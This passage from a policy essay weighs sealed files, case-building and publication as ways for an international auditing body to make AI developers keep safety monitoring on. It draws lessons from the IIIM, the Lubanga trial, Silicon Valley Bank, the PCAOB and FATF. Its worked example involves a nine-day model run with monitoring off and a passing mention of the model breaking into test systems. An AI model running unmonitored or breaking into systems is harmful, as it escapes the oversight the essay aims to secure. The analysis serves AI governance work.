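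The third remedy is to deposit copies with several states. If five governments hold the file and each has a 10 percent chance of deciding to release it, r is 41 percent when any one of them may act alone and below 1 percent when three must agree. These figures assume that the governments decide independently. Allies of the host state probably would not, so the benefit of multiple holders would be smaller.

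Letting any one government release the file increases the risk of leaks. It also means that a rival of the host state might publish the file even if the developer had behaved perfectly since the first run. A developer that expects to suffer the loss whether or not it complies has no reason to comply.

States could instead hold a hash of the file, a short code that anyone with the file can compute and that changes if someone alters the contents. In *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, equipment similarly captures evidence and commits to it before anyone evaluates it. Without revealing anything about the logs, a dated register of hashes would let the states see when a file due for release had not appeared, and check after its release that nobody had changed it.

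### Blackmail, unseen evidence and ageing files

A body that threatens to publish evidence unless a developer does as it asks resembles a blackmailer, even if it has a right to publish. Officials who can choose whether to publish the file could ask for things unrelated to monitoring, such as access to another model or public support for the body's budget. Member governments could also ask for favours of their own.

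A published rule resolves most of this objection. It limits the demand to the conduct that the file concerns, sets the consequence in advance, and prevents officials from trading extensions for favors. It also makes the threat more believable, so fairness and credibility do not conflict here. Secrecy could still cause suspicion. The Cato Institute (2026) complains that outsiders cannot verify the US government's confidential evaluations of AI models and may suspect that a company won approval through cronyism. An auditing body could reduce such suspicion by publishing how many files it holds and how many it has released, without naming companies.

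A developer also cannot answer evidence it has not seen. Iran made this complaint about the intelligence file that the International Atomic Energy Agency held on its nuclear work. The problem is less serious for the nine-day logs than for evidence such as an email that an employee secretly copied. The body might give the developer a summary of the email, or let a lawyer with security clearance read it on the developer's behalf. If either would expose the employee, the body should not threaten to release the email.

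Oyieke reports that critics in Kenya thought hiding the names helped powerful people escape, because the public didn't know whom to pressure. A week after Annan handed over the envelope, Kenya's human rights commission published its own list of suspects and said it did not want to wait for the ICC, Time reported.

A threat also fails if its target does not know the file exists. But announcing "a sealed file on company X" could frighten investors as much as releasing it would. The body could avoid this by routinely keeping a sealed file on every developer. The existence of a file would then not suggest wrongdoing, and executives would still know that it contained the record of their own runs.

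Sealed files also become a weaker deterrent as they age. *Timely inspection and deterrence* studies agreements with a "critical time", the time within which inspectors must detect a violation for the agreement to achieve its purpose. Monitoring is meant to stop a model before it does harm, so its critical time may be minutes. Logs that come out later can only discourage the next run, and customers may not care about a model the developer has since retired. In the worked example, once L has fallen to $400 million, even certain release is not enough to deter the developer.

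Evidence about people's conduct stays relevant longer than technical logs do. In three years, customers and regulators may still care whether the executive who switched the monitoring off also lied to inspectors, especially if that executive still runs the company. The body could therefore set early release dates for technical logs and later ones for evidence of deception. Testimony needs extra care, because a long delay gives the people it implicates more time to pressure the witnesses.

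### Due process before release

Fair procedure makes deterrence stronger as well as more legitimate. *Timely inspection and deterrence* compares the gain from breaking a rule with the payoff from obeying it, and a developer that obeys may still suffer if the body accuses it wrongly. If f is the chance of a wrongful finding against a compliant developer, the condition becomes

(p − f) × r × L > g

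If f is 0.1 and the other numbers stay the same, r has to exceed 0.25 instead of 0.2. If f were as high as p, obeying the rule would offer no protection, so the threat would not deter violations.

The body would need to publish its release rule before the conduct took place. It would then have to give the developer written notice of the finding, the evidence or a fair summary of it, and a fixed time to reply. The CPT's procedure includes a similar chance to respond. People who had not run the investigation should decide, applying a stated standard of proof and giving reasons. They should remove attack instructions and the names of witnesses and victims before release, and print the developer's reply beside the finding.

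A higher voting threshold guards against mistakes but makes release less likely. If each member of a nine-person panel independently favours release with a probability of 0.6, a simple majority will form 73 percent of the time and a two-thirds majority 48 percent. In the worked example, either figure leaves r well above what deterrence requires.

The developer should also be able to ask a court or an independent reviewer to stop a mistaken release of the file. That review needs its own deadline, or the company's lawyers could keep the file closed until people lost interest in the model. For the nine-day run, 30 days to reply and another 30 for the review would probably be enough, since the main factual question is whether the monitoring was on.

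## The cases for prosecution and for publication

With either private letters or sealed files, the auditing body still bargains with the developer over what outsiders will learn. Some opponents of this bargaining would send the nine days of logs to a regulator or court, while others would publish what the inspectors found.

### Building cases for other people's courts

The UN's International, Impartial and Independent Mechanism (IIIM) works only for courts. It collects evidence of the worst crimes committed in Syria since March 2011, but it cannot charge anyone or hold a trial.

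By 2016 a UN commission of inquiry had published several reports on atrocities in Syria and had urged the Security Council to refer them to international justice. IIIM's *Mandate* explains that the Council was deadlocked and the ICC lacked jurisdiction over most of the crimes, so the General Assembly created a body to prepare cases for whichever court might later hear them. The vote was 105 to 15, with 52 abstentions, according to Security Council Report's *A/RES/71/248*. International Peace Institute's *The International, Impartial and Independent Mechanism to Assist in the Investigation* (2017) records that several opponents accused the Assembly of interfering in Syria's domestic affairs and argued that it had no power to set up a prosecutor. The mechanism does not prosecute anyone, which partly answers these objections. States that host AI developers would probably raise the same objections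 to an auditing body, and its founders could give the same answer.

A typical case starts when a national prosecutor, say in Germany, asks the mechanism for help investigating a former prison guard. Staff search their repository for relevant material. They may also trace and interview witnesses, write an analysis of who commanded whom, or testify at the trial. The mechanism shares material only with jurisdictions that respect human rights, including the right to a fair trial, and that would not apply the death penalty to the offence. Whoever supplied the material must also have agreed beforehand.

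IIIM (2026) counted about 1,100 packages of evidence in its repository in April 2026. A package can be one interview or a whole hard drive. The IIIM had received 560 requests concerning 371 investigations, and had supported 270 of those investigations and 31 trials. The requests up to January came from 17 jurisdictions.

Some of the mechanism's work has had substantial results. In March 2026 a Paris court convicted Sabri Essid, a French member of the Islamic State group (ISIL), in his absence of genocide and crimes against the Yazidi minority. One of the mechanism's staff testified about its report on ISIL, which helped the judges decide whether the group's attack on civilians met the legal definition of a crime against humanity. The mechanism's head told the United Nations General Assembly in 2024 that its evidence had allowed prosecutors in Germany to add war crimes charges. The mechanism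 also supported investigations that led French judges to issue arrest warrants for Syria's former president, Bashar al-Assad.

The case most like that of an AI developer is the prosecution of Lafarge, a cement company. In April 2026 a Paris court convicted Lafarge and several former executives of financing terrorist groups. Its Syrian subsidiary had paid armed groups, including ISIL, in 2013 and 2014 to keep a plant running. The mechanism had given investigators evidence and a legal analysis. The company received the maximum criminal fine, €1.125 million, which is very little for a multinational. But the former chief executive was sentenced to six years in prison, and seven other former executives to between 18 months and seven years. Executives at an AI developer would take the threat of prison seriously even if their company could easily afford the fine.

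The judgment came about 12 years after the last payments. At the 5 percent annual discount rate used earlier, a penalty that far off is worth a little more than half its full amount, and by then the developer would have replaced the model many times.

It is hard to judge how much the mechanism contributed to any of these verdicts. The courts also heard other evidence, and most accounts of the mechanism's help come from the mechanism itself. It has permission to name only 40 of the proceedings it has supported.

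### What a case-building body cannot do

The mechanism depends on others for evidence. It had no access to Syria until Assad's government fell in December 2024. It first collected evidence there on a visit to the Al-Khatib detention centre in Damascus, with the new government's support, and used the visit to help German prosecutors with a trial that opened in April 2026. Even so, IIIM's *Report of the International, Impartial and Independent Mechanism* (2026) explains that the mechanism has paused a case file on attacks in 2017. To finish the file, it would need Syrian government archives, witnesses inside the country and more material from the chemical weapons inspectorate. An AI auditing body with no right of entry would also depend on others for evidence.

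The conditions for sharing can also keep evidence from authorities that could use it. Syria's existing criminal code keeps the death penalty and does not cover the full range of international crimes, so the mechanism cannot freely pass its files to the courts closest to the victims. In September 2026 it was still discussing a cooperation framework with the Syrian authorities, according to IIIM's *Strengthening cooperation across borders is critical to advancing accountability* (2026). An AI body might set a similar condition, for example that a regulator must not pass a developer's trade secrets to companies in its own country. A government that favours a national developer might not meet that condition and yet be the only one whose law covers the conduct.

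Building cases also takes a lot of labour. The mechanism's staffing and resources from the regular UN budget have not grown since 2020, and its proposed budget for 2026 was 14.5 percent lower than the year before. It has turned down requests for analysis and witness interviews, and prosecutors wait longer for replies.

A more basic difficulty is that the mechanism was designed to preserve evidence of crimes until a court could try them, while misconduct by an AI developer may not be a crime. Torture and the murder of prisoners were already crimes in 2011. If the nine-day run broke only the company's own policy, no criminal court could punish it later, even if the body had kept the logs carefully, because legal systems generally forbid punishing people for conduct that was lawful at the time. The logs might still support a civil claim, perhaps by investors whom the company had told that monitoring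 was always on.

### Lubanga: a promise that stopped a trial

An investigator who depends on people who volunteer information has to promise them something in return. In 2008, such promises halted the case that was due to be the ICC's first trial.

Thomas Lubanga Dyilo led an armed group in the Democratic Republic of Congo. He was charged with recruiting children and using them in fighting in 2002 and 2003, according to UN News' *International Criminal Court suspends case against Congolese rebel militia chief*. Prosecutors had obtained much of their information from the UN and other organisations working in Congo during the conflict. These organisations feared for their staff and wanted their help kept secret.

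Article 54(3)(e) of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, lets the prosecutor agree not to disclose documents received in confidence "solely for the purpose of generating new evidence". For instance, investigators might learn from a confidential memo which village to visit. The prosecutor can then present what they find there to the judges while keeping the memo secret.

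The prosecutors used the article much more broadly. They collected documents in bulk, intending to pick out what they wanted for the trial and ask permission afterwards. Lubanga's lawyers put the total in the case at about 8,000. One reason, the prosecutors said, was that they could not have opened the investigation without the UN's material. They had also collected it before choosing suspects, so they could not yet tell which documents might help a particular defendant.

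Article 67(2) of the same treaty requires prosecutors to give the defence any evidence that tends to show innocence, lessen guilt or cast doubt on the prosecution's evidence. If it is unclear whether this duty applies, the judges decide. By June 2008 the prosecutors had identified 207 items that they could not hand over, 95 of them potentially exculpatory (helpful to the accused) and 112 relevant to preparing the defence. The UN had supplied 156 of the 207. The withheld material included indications that Lubanga had acted under duress, had tried to demobilise child soldiers, or had lacked sufficient command over the people who committed the crimes.

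In April 2008 the judges ordered the prosecutors to show them the documents, but the prosecutors answered that the agreements forbade even that. The judges then asked for descriptions of the documents and reasons for thinking them harmless to the case, and the prosecutors said they could not supply those either. Even after the judges promised to keep whatever they read confidential, the UN and at least one other source refused access. Six unidentified sources supplied 32 documents with passages removed. Two weeks before the trial date, the UN offered to explore ways of giving the judges "elements of information" from 33 other documents.

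The prosecutors argued that they had already given the defence similar evidence from unrestricted sources, and that nothing they were withholding would change the verdict. The judges rejected both arguments in the ICC's *Decision on the consequences of non-disclosure of exculpatory materials* (2008). They held that an accused person is entitled to evidence even when it resembles evidence already disclosed, and that judges, not prosecutors, decide what might affect the verdict. They called the use of Article 54(3)(e) "a wholesale and serious abuse" and stayed the trial, halting it without ruling on guilt. They did not need to find bad faith to do this. The judges wrote that they stayed the trial with great reluctance, partly because the victims would lose their chance to be heard.

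The court ordered Lubanga's release, then suspended that order. In September the judges refused to lift the stay, insisting that they and the appeal judges must be able to see every document without redactions, according to International Law Observer's *Trial Chamber maintains stay of proceedings in Lubanga Case*. The sources agreed in October to let the judges read everything. After the review, the judges were no longer concerned about the documents' value to the defence, according to JURIST's *ICC to resume Lubanga trial after agreement to release evidence* (2008), and they lifted the stay in November, so keeping the documents secret had apparently damaged the case more than their contents would have.

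The trial opened on 26 January 2009, seven months late. Confidentiality caused trouble again in 2010. The ICC's *Decision on the "Prosecution's Urgent Request for Variation of the Time-Limit"* (2010) records that prosecutors asked for more time to tell the defence who one of their intermediaries was, or else for a pause in the trial. *Why Lubanga's Trial Resumes* (2011) reports that in March 2011 the judges published their reasons for refusing to end the trial permanently for abuse of process. The court convicted Lubanga in 2012.

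### Promises that can survive a trial

The same thing could happen in the nine-day case. Suppose an engineer gives inspectors an email on the promise that nobody else will see it. The email shows that an executive approved the run, and a regulator brings charges. But further down the email, the head of security assures the executive that a backup monitor is working. A court that follows the ICC's approach would want the defence to have that line. If the body keeps its promise, the regulator may have to drop the case, and if it breaks the promise, other engineers will stop talking to inspectors.

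The appeal judges in Lubanga upheld the stay and set out a procedure for such conflicts. Under the ICC's *Judgment on the appeal of the Prosecutor* (2008), the promise still binds the court, which cannot order disclosure to the defence without the source's consent. But the judges must receive the material, and they examine it with only the prosecutor present to decide whether the defence would normally be entitled to it. If so, the prosecutor takes that ruling to the source and asks for consent. If the source still refuses, the judges consider whether other measures can keep the trial fair.

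The prosecutors had suggested several such measures: looking for similar evidence that carried no restriction, providing a summary, conceding what the document would prove, or changing or withdrawing the charge. In the engineer's case, the regulator could concede that the executive had been told of a working backup. That might protect the engineer, but it would weaken the charge considerably. When no measure is enough, the trial cannot go ahead.

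An auditing body should therefore never promise to keep evidence from a judge. It could instead promise that neither the company nor the public will see the material without the source's consent, and warn that a court may read it in private. Some engineers would refuse those terms, and the body would lose what they know, but it would know from the start which evidence a regulator could rely on.

The audit body should also decide, when it receives each item, whether to treat it as a lead or as possible evidence. An engineer's tip that the email exists can serve as a lead. If inspectors have the power to demand the original from the company's server, the copy they obtain that way isn't covered by any promise of confidentiality to the engineer. Without that power, they may never get any copy but the engineer's, and they will be strongly tempted to take everything in confidence. An ICC judge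 in another Congolese case counted 1,632 documents that prosecutors had collected under Article 54(3)(e), although the case concerned a single day's attack on one village.

The IIIM's rule on consent leaves it with a similar problem. It asks other UN bodies to limit redactions to what is strictly necessary, so that courts can use what they send. But because the IIIM is separate from the prosecutors it helps, a document that favours an accused person could stay in its repository and never reach the prosecutor, and the defence might not know to ask for it. An AI auditing body that supplied regulators would need a duty to search its own files for anything that helped the developer, and to tell the regulator that such material existed.

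### Publication by default

A prosecution requires a law, a willing prosecutor and often several years. An international auditing body may have none of these, but it can usually tell people what it knows. If the letter were public, investors could respond to the nine days by selling their shares or suing over misleading statements. Insurers could charge the developer more or exclude such accidents from its cover, and legislators could question its executives in public and write the missing law.

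Syria's case suggests that publicity alone may not be enough to stop abuses. The UN commission of inquiry reports in public, while the UN mechanism for Syria builds files for courts, according to a United Nations note on the mechanism. The commission produced dozens of reports in nearly 15 years under Paulo Sérgio Pinheiro, according to Daily Sabah's *Head of UN's Syria inquiry body Pinheiro steps down after 15 years*. The newspaper Al Bayan reported that Pinheiro, on leaving, named the total absence of accountability as a main reason the crimes had continued.

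Publicity did not restrain Assad's government, which was fighting for survival. But the commission's reports were later part of the case for creating the mechanism in 2016, and the commission has since given the mechanism material and helped it reach witnesses. Publicity should have more effect on an AI developer, which depends far more on customers and investors than Assad's government did on foreign opinion. Studies of public lists of offenders are a better guide than Syria to the size of that effect.

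### What to print and what to hold back

Supporters of publication would allow some redactions. An opinion column in Financial Express, an Indian newspaper, distinguishes protecting technical details from protecting a company from embarrassment. Under its proposal, evaluators would control their own technical conclusions. The company could correct mistakes, add evidence and identify information whose release would create a credible security risk, but a dispute over wording could not block publication of a finding. An independent reviewer with security expertise would decide what to leave out. The published version would give the conclusion, the reasons for each redaction and any important disagreement.

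A public finding on the nine-day run could then be short. It would give the dates, the promise in the company's policy and confirmation that the monitoring was off. It would also report that inspectors found no resulting damage and that the company had since restored the monitoring. If the company maintained that reviewing the logs each evening counted as live monitoring, the finding would include that reply. A note would explain that the reviewer had removed one passage on how the model broke into test systems and another that identified an engineer. An investor or legislator could understand the failure without either passage.

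The reviewer would need to read the complete original. The Lubanga judges refused to rely on the prosecutors' word or on extracts, and a reviewer who saw only a developer's summary of a passage likewise could not tell whether the passage was dangerous or merely embarrassing. The column also calls for settling the rules before any argument begins, which is sensible given the disputes in 2026 over what AI companies may remove from evaluators' reports.

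Leaving out the method does not always make a finding safe to publish. If a report states that a certain model can defeat a widely used security product, attackers learn which model to use and which product to target, even without instructions. A report that a company's monitoring is off at weekends would help a thief for as long as that remained true. The body could delay publishing such findings until the company had fixed the fault or a final date had passed, and only the independent reviewer could extend that date. The reviewer would sometimes make mistakes, and a mistaken decision to publish cannot be reversed. The case for publication is therefore much stronger for failures of conduct, such as missing monitoring or a skipped test, than for newly discovered abilities of a model.

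The objection that publication helps rivals covers two kinds of harm. Details of how a developer trained its model or arranged its chips would give competitors valuable information for free, so the reviewer should remove them from the report. A finding that the developer broke its own safety policy gives competitors only a sales argument. Publication is meant to work partly through this second harm, which is fair as long as the competitors face the same inspections. It would be less fair if some of them were based in countries outside the arrangement, because their lapses would stay hidden. The body could partly correct for this by stating in each report which developers it does not inspect.

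The column does not address a harder problem, which is that publication can make staff guarded with inspectors. Bank supervisors cite this problem to defend their own secrecy. In the earlier worked example, a policy of normally publishing deters as long as the chance of detection exceeds one in eight. Publication can therefore make staff much less candid and still deter, provided that automatic logs record the conduct. Inspectors would still need testimony about what the logs leave out, so the body could publish its findings and keep the underlying interviews confidential, subject to the exception for judges.

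Publication can also get in the way of prosecution. A detailed report might prompt suspects to destroy records, or show witnesses what others had said. Prosecutors would want the nine days of logs kept quiet until they had secured the company's emails, while investors and the public would want to know at once. The body could publish its finding promptly and, if a prosecutor asked in writing, hold back the supporting evidence for a fixed period that a judge could renew. If that period ended without charges, the body would publish the rest, except what the reviewer had removed and what the body had promised its sources it would protect.

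## Whether private pressure changes conduct

The arguments for private letters, sealed files and publication all depend on what organisations do after an inspector tells them privately that something is wrong. There is almost no data on this from frontier AI. There is more from banking, auditing, aviation and anti-money-laundering work, because inspectors have worked in these fields for decades and some of their regulators changed the secrecy rules on known dates.

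Private pressure works better than the public record suggests. A letter that gets a fault corrected stays confidential, but governments publish the file when private pressure fails badly enough, as happened with Silicon Valley Bank.

### Thirty-one open findings

Silicon Valley Bank, a California bank that served technology companies, had about $212 billion in assets when it failed on 10 March 2023. Its examiners knew it was badly managed. The Federal Reserve's 2023 review counted 31 open supervisory findings on safety and soundness, about three times the number at similar banks. Examiners issued six of them in November 2021 about the bank's planning for a cash shortage, and three more about governance in May 2022, when they also told the bank that its risk-management programme was "not effective".

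The bank's directors often treated these findings as paperwork. When the bank broke its own limit on interest rate risk in April 2022, managers changed their model's assumption about how long deposits would stay, which removed the breach but left the risk in place. After the bank failed its internal tests of whether it could survive a loss of deposits, managers raised some funding capacity, but too slowly, and switched to less demanding assumptions for the tests. An AI developer could do the same by redefining "live monitoring" to include the evening review of logs.

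The examiners had strong legal powers and hardly used them. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco could set the bank's ratings itself, but in practice its staff first sought agreement from the Federal Reserve Board's staff in Washington. Formal penalties for a bank of this size needed Washington's approval. Staff told the reviewers that for several years they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof, though no written policy required this. They responded by collecting more evidence, and kept doing so while the bank got worse.

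The examiners' earlier leniency also made it harder for them to be strict later. In November 2021 they concluded that the bank's weaknesses in managing cash were fundamental, but they had rated it satisfactory in July and doubted whether they could reasonably change the rating so soon. They did not downgrade the bank until August 2022. They also noticed weaknesses in its handling of interest rate risk in the 2020, 2021 and 2022 examinations, but raised them only as advice until they issued a formal finding in November 2022.

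In 2021 the examiners told the bank to expect a memorandum of understanding (a private written agreement) about its information technology. They then dropped the memorandum because they thought policymakers would not pursue it. In 2022 they began to draft a broader agreement, but they still had not delivered it when the bank collapsed more than seven months later. In the deterrence condition set out earlier, p was close to 1, since the examiners had found many of the faults. But r, the chance that anyone would act on them, must have looked low to managers who had just seen the examiners drop the first agreement.

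This evidence comes from one bank, and the Federal Reserve was reviewing its own work. The Fed acknowledges in its review that a single failure gives little basis for dividing the blame among managers, rules, examiners and an unusually fast rise in interest rates. It is also unclear whether secrecy was the problem. Publishing the findings in 2021 might have led depositors to leave gradually while the bank was still fairly sound, or it might have caused the same run two years earlier. After the bank announced a loss and a plan to raise capital, depositors withdrew more than $40 billion in one day. The case supports a stronger inference about escalation, because nothing forced anyone to act when the number of findings reached ten, twenty or thirty.

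US supervisors have since moved towards fewer findings. In principles published in November 2025, the Federal Reserve told its examiners to concentrate on material financial risks and spend less effort on procedures and documentation. The OCC's instructions of August 2026 have the same aim. Supporters can argue that Silicon Valley Bank's 31 findings may have drawn attention away from the two or three that mattered. But several of the bank's early findings concerned governance and planning, which examiners might now treat as procedural until a loss was near.

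### What changed when bank orders became public

Before 1989, US regulators generally kept their formal orders against banks secret. After a wave of failures among savings and loan associations, Congress required regulators to publish these orders. *Observing Enforcement* (Kleymenova and Tomy, 2022) compares what regulators did before and after the change. The comparison required finding orders that regulators had never published, and an earlier version of the paper, *Regulators' Disclosure Decisions* (Kleymenova and Tomy, 2019), describes a new sampling technique for identifying them.

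Publicity led the regulators to issue more orders, intervene sooner and rely more on warning signs that the public could also see. Their documents became longer and more complex and contained more boilerplate. The changes in how early and how often they intervened were larger in counties where more people read newspapers, which suggests that regulators were responding to scrutiny and not merely to the troubles of the time.

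The effects on banks were harsher. A 2020 draft of the study, summarised in the Chicago Booth research digest *Teamwork Counts More for Men Than Women*, found that depositors withdrew money from banks under a public order. Those banks improved their capital ratios by 1 percent relative to banks without an order. But they were 36 to 45 percent more likely to fail than banks under order in the years when orders were secret, and they failed nearly nine months earlier.

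Those figures do not show whether publication did good or harm. Closing a hopeless bank nine months sooner saves money, because its managers have less time to gamble with what is left, but destroying a bank that could have recovered is a waste. Kleymenova and Tomy, in *Disclosure of Supervisory Actions and Deposit Volatility*, traced the withdrawn deposits mainly to neighbouring banks and found that they came back in the years after the order ended. Depositors seem to have treated the order as a warning about the bank's current condition, and its end as a sign that the condition had improved.

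Severe enforcement can also harm people outside the bank. *The real effects of regulatory enforcement actions* (Danisewicz, McGowan and colleagues, 2014) examined severe actions, such as cease-and-desist orders, against banks that operated in a single local market. Income growth and the number of businesses fell in those markets and unemployment rose, though the effects were temporary. Banks know that a regulator that foresees such damage has a legitimate reason to hesitate.

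The before-and-after design does not isolate the effect of ending secrecy, because the 1989 law also strengthened regulators' powers to punish and came during a banking crisis. The newspaper comparison helps with this objection, since the new powers applied in every county, but it helps less with the figures on failure. If regulators began to issue orders sooner and to different banks, the banks under order after 1989 were not comparable to those before.

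The effect on regulators supports the case for publishing audit findings about AI developers, because slow and timid examiners were part of the problem at Silicon Valley Bank. The greater reliance on public signals is worrying, however, because the nine-day run left no trace outside the company. An auditing body that expected the press to judge its work might focus on incidents journalists already knew about and neglect the hidden ones that only it could find.

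### Twelve months to correct a fault

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. Congress created it in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Its two-part inspection reports combine the approaches that the banking regulators used one after the other. The first part is public from the start and describes serious faults in particular audits without naming the client. The second part, which by law is confidential at first, criticises the firm's quality control system, meaning the training, supervision and checking that should prevent such faults.

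PCAOB's *Additional Insights on the Remediation Process* (2023) explains how a criticism can become public. The firm has 12 months from the date of the report to show that it has dealt with the problem. The PCAOB expects the largest firms to send a preliminary plan within 60 days. Staff comment on drafts, and after the deadline they judge the firm's efforts by five criteria:

- whether the firm changed anything
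- whether the change addresses the criticism
- whether the firm designed it well
- how far the firm had put it into practice by the deadline
- whether it works, or can be expected to

The staff then make a recommendation to the board, which decides. A firm that loses has 30 days to ask the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, to review the decision. Unless the SEC overturns it, the criticism becomes public.

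Slides that PCAOB staff prepared for an advisory council in 2026 give an example with dates, for a firm that the regulator inspects every year.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2024 | End of the financial year that the audit covers |
| April to August 2025 | Inspectors review the audit |
| 31 March 2026 | Date of the report, with its quality control criticisms secret |
| By 30 June 2026 | Target for releasing the public part |
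| 31 March 2027 | Firm's deadline for correcting the criticisms |
| July to December 2027 | Target for the board's decision |

In the past, the board has taken between four months and three years after the firm's deadline to decide. If it took three years in this example, investors would learn of the criticism in 2030, more than five years after the end of the year in question. The threat of publication loses much of its force because the board has no fixed deadline of its own.

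PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) reports the board's decisions on whether firms had corrected the faults criticized in 101 inspection reports. In about 66 percent of them, the board was satisfied on every criticism. In the other 34 percent, the firm had failed to correct at least one fault in time, which left something to publish, even though the firms had a year, a clear deadline, free advice from the staff and, on average, two drafts with comments.

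The 66 percent figure does not measure conduct directly, because the board can be satisfied with a firm that has chosen suitable steps and is making reasonable progress with them. Strong efforts can outweigh a later inspection that finds the same kind of fault. The figure also has no comparison group, since every firm faces the threat of publication, so it does not show how many would have fixed their faults without that threat.

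*Analysis of Satisfactory and Unsatisfactory Remediation Determinations*, which PCAOB staff wrote for discussion in 2026, reports that firms were far more likely to satisfy the board when a criticism was new than when it had come back. The paper does not represent the board's policy. It covers 34 firms, 19 of which the PCAOB inspects every year and 15 every three years. The staff do not explain how they picked the firms or give overall percentages.

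Among the firms whose responses failed, one answered a criticism of its quality reviewers with training that only two of its seven reviewing partners attended. Others asserted that staff already took due care, but sent no evidence. The successful firms changed the work itself by introducing mandatory forms that prompted the auditor for each required step, hiring an experienced outside reviewer, or making promotion depend on the results. By this standard, a memo reminding engineers to leave the monitoring on would fail, but software that prevents the model from starting unless the monitor is running would probably pass.

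First and repeated faults may differ because a repeated fault is harder to fix, or because the firm never much wanted to fix it. Either way, recurrence is a good reason for an auditing body to escalate to stronger measures, as in Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid.

### What release does to an audit firm

The threat of publishing criticism gives a regulator leverage only if publication would hurt the firm. In a 2014 study, the accounting researcher Albert Nagy compared audit firms' market share before and after the PCAOB released its criticisms of their quality control, and found that they lost clients. A firm that cannot satisfy its regulator in 12 months may also be losing clients for other reasons, but the result fits the theory behind conditional disclosure.

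Clients can easily leave a small audit firm, but leaving one of the Big Four is harder, because a multinational has perhaps three alternatives and may already buy consulting from one of them, which can rule that firm out as its auditor. In October 2011 the PCAOB published criticisms of Deloitte, the first time it had done this to a Big Four firm, and Deloitte remained one of the four.

Public findings can also bring lawsuits. The University of Kansas's *Inspection reports expose audit firms to litigation, study finds* (2020) describes research by Nathan Lundstrom, a former auditor, who found that disclosing inspection findings increases audit firms' legal risk. The added risk raises L, the loss in the deterrence condition. It also gives firms a reason to fight each finding before it becomes public, and they have the lawyers to do so.

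Phillip Lamoreaux's 2016 study comes closest to testing inspection itself. Foreign companies that list their shares in the United States use auditors from their own countries, and some of those countries, including China, would not let the PCAOB inspect them. The study could therefore compare auditors who were open to inspection with auditors who were not, all working under the same American standards. Those open to inspection more often warned that a client might not survive the year and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulated earnings.

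Countries did not decide at random whether to admit foreign inspectors, and a government that refuses them may also regulate laxly at home. Lamoreaux's result also can't separate the effect of private pressure from that of public pressure, since inspected firms faced both. It does show how much depends on inspectors having access. Whether to publish the nine days of logs matters little in a country that never lets inspectors see them.

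### When the numbers improve

On 13 August 2026 the PCAOB released its latest inspection reports on the six largest US audit firms. Inspectors found serious faults in 8 percent of the Big Four audits they checked for 2025, down from 20 percent in 2024 and 26 percent in 2022 and 2023. Ernst & Young's rate fell from 28 percent to about 5 percent in a single year. The firm credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*.

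George Kramer, a lawyer who spent 12 years at the regulator, is sceptical. He puts the odds of such a large fall happening by chance at 1 in 14,000 in *Are the Big Four Auditors PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026). The earlier trend would have led to about 14 or 17 percent, depending on the starting point. Something therefore changed, and it may have been the inspections rather than the audits.

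Firms see their reports in draft and have 30 days to challenge the findings confidentially with the board. All four reports carried the same date one year, but the next year's dates ran from 21 May to 22 July, with Ernst & Young's last. Kramer suspects that one or more firms persuaded the board to remove findings, though he concedes that this is speculation because he cannot see the process. The law would stop the board from explaining the dates even if the reason were innocent.

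The PCAOB may have become a softer regulator. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish it, but the Senate took that provision out of the bill. The SEC then replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Votes to Halve Leaders’ Pay, Cut Budget 9%* (2025) reports that the PCAOB's budget for 2026 fell to $362.1 million and that its workforce would shrink. A law firm has told auditors that there has never been a better time to challenge inspection findings.

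In March 2026 the PCAOB published criticisms that a firm had failed to correct within 12 months, so the conditional threat of publication still operates (PCAOB, 2026). In November it approved a strategic plan that runs to 2030 and announced five specialised enforcement units (PCAOB, *All Auditor Updates*). The SEC also approved changes to the standard for audit firms' quality control systems, and the standard takes effect on 15 December (Bramwell, 2026, *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*). The board wants its inspectors to look more at those systems and less at individual audits.

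A falling number of findings is weak evidence that conduct has improved. The number could fall because audits got better, inspectors became more lenient or lobbying succeeded. A firm can also prepare for the inspections it knows are coming, as KPMG did when PCAOB employees leaked it the list of audits they planned to inspect. The rate of findings doesn't measure harm either. *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), from the Center for Audit Quality, an industry body, identifies a single restatement of accounts among the 312 audits that inspectors reviewed in 2025. Most faults in an audit may conceal nothing serious, but errors may also take longer than a year to surface.

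An AI auditing body would need a measure that neither it nor the developer could easily manipulate. For monitoring, automatic records of every model run, held outside the company, would be better than a count of findings.

### When the target is a government

An international body would have to press states as well as companies. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air safety, audits how well governments oversee their airlines and airports. It began in the 1990s with voluntary, confidential audits. In 1999 the audits became compulsory, and ICAO circulated summaries to other member states but kept the full reports confidential. In 2006 the heads of national aviation authorities agreed that states should let ICAO publish their results on its website by March 2008, and that ICAO would name any states that had not consented.

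Most governments consented. Refusing would have put a state on a public list anyway, and passengers and insurers would have drawn their own conclusions. An AI body could easily do the same by publishing which developers and host states had and had not accepted its disclosure rule. It would have to establish regular audits first, as ICAO did, because a government that has already let inspectors in has less to lose by agreeing to disclosure.

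It is much harder to say whether publication made flying safer. ICAO had widened its audits in 2005, just before the disclosure rules changed. The United States was already restricting airlines from countries that failed its own assessments, and the European Union began publishing a list of banned airlines in 2006. A ban takes away an airline's routes, which is more direct pressure than a poor score on a website. All of these could have contributed to any fall in accidents after 2008.

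The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism, offers better evidence. It publicly lists countries whose systems fall short, including a "grey list" of countries under closer watch. A country that does badly in an evaluation normally gets about a year to improve before FATF considers listing it, so FATF also uses conditional disclosure. Trager's proposed standards organisation for AI would adopt a similar grey list.

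Julia Morse, a political scientist, studied the list's effects in a 2019 article and a later book by comparing how soon listed and unlisted countries made the financing of terrorism a crime in the way the standards require. Listed countries acted sooner, and the effect was stronger where a country depended more on international finance. FATF fines nobody, but banks that read the list ask a listed country's banks more questions, charge them more or stop dealing with them, and finance ministers notice.

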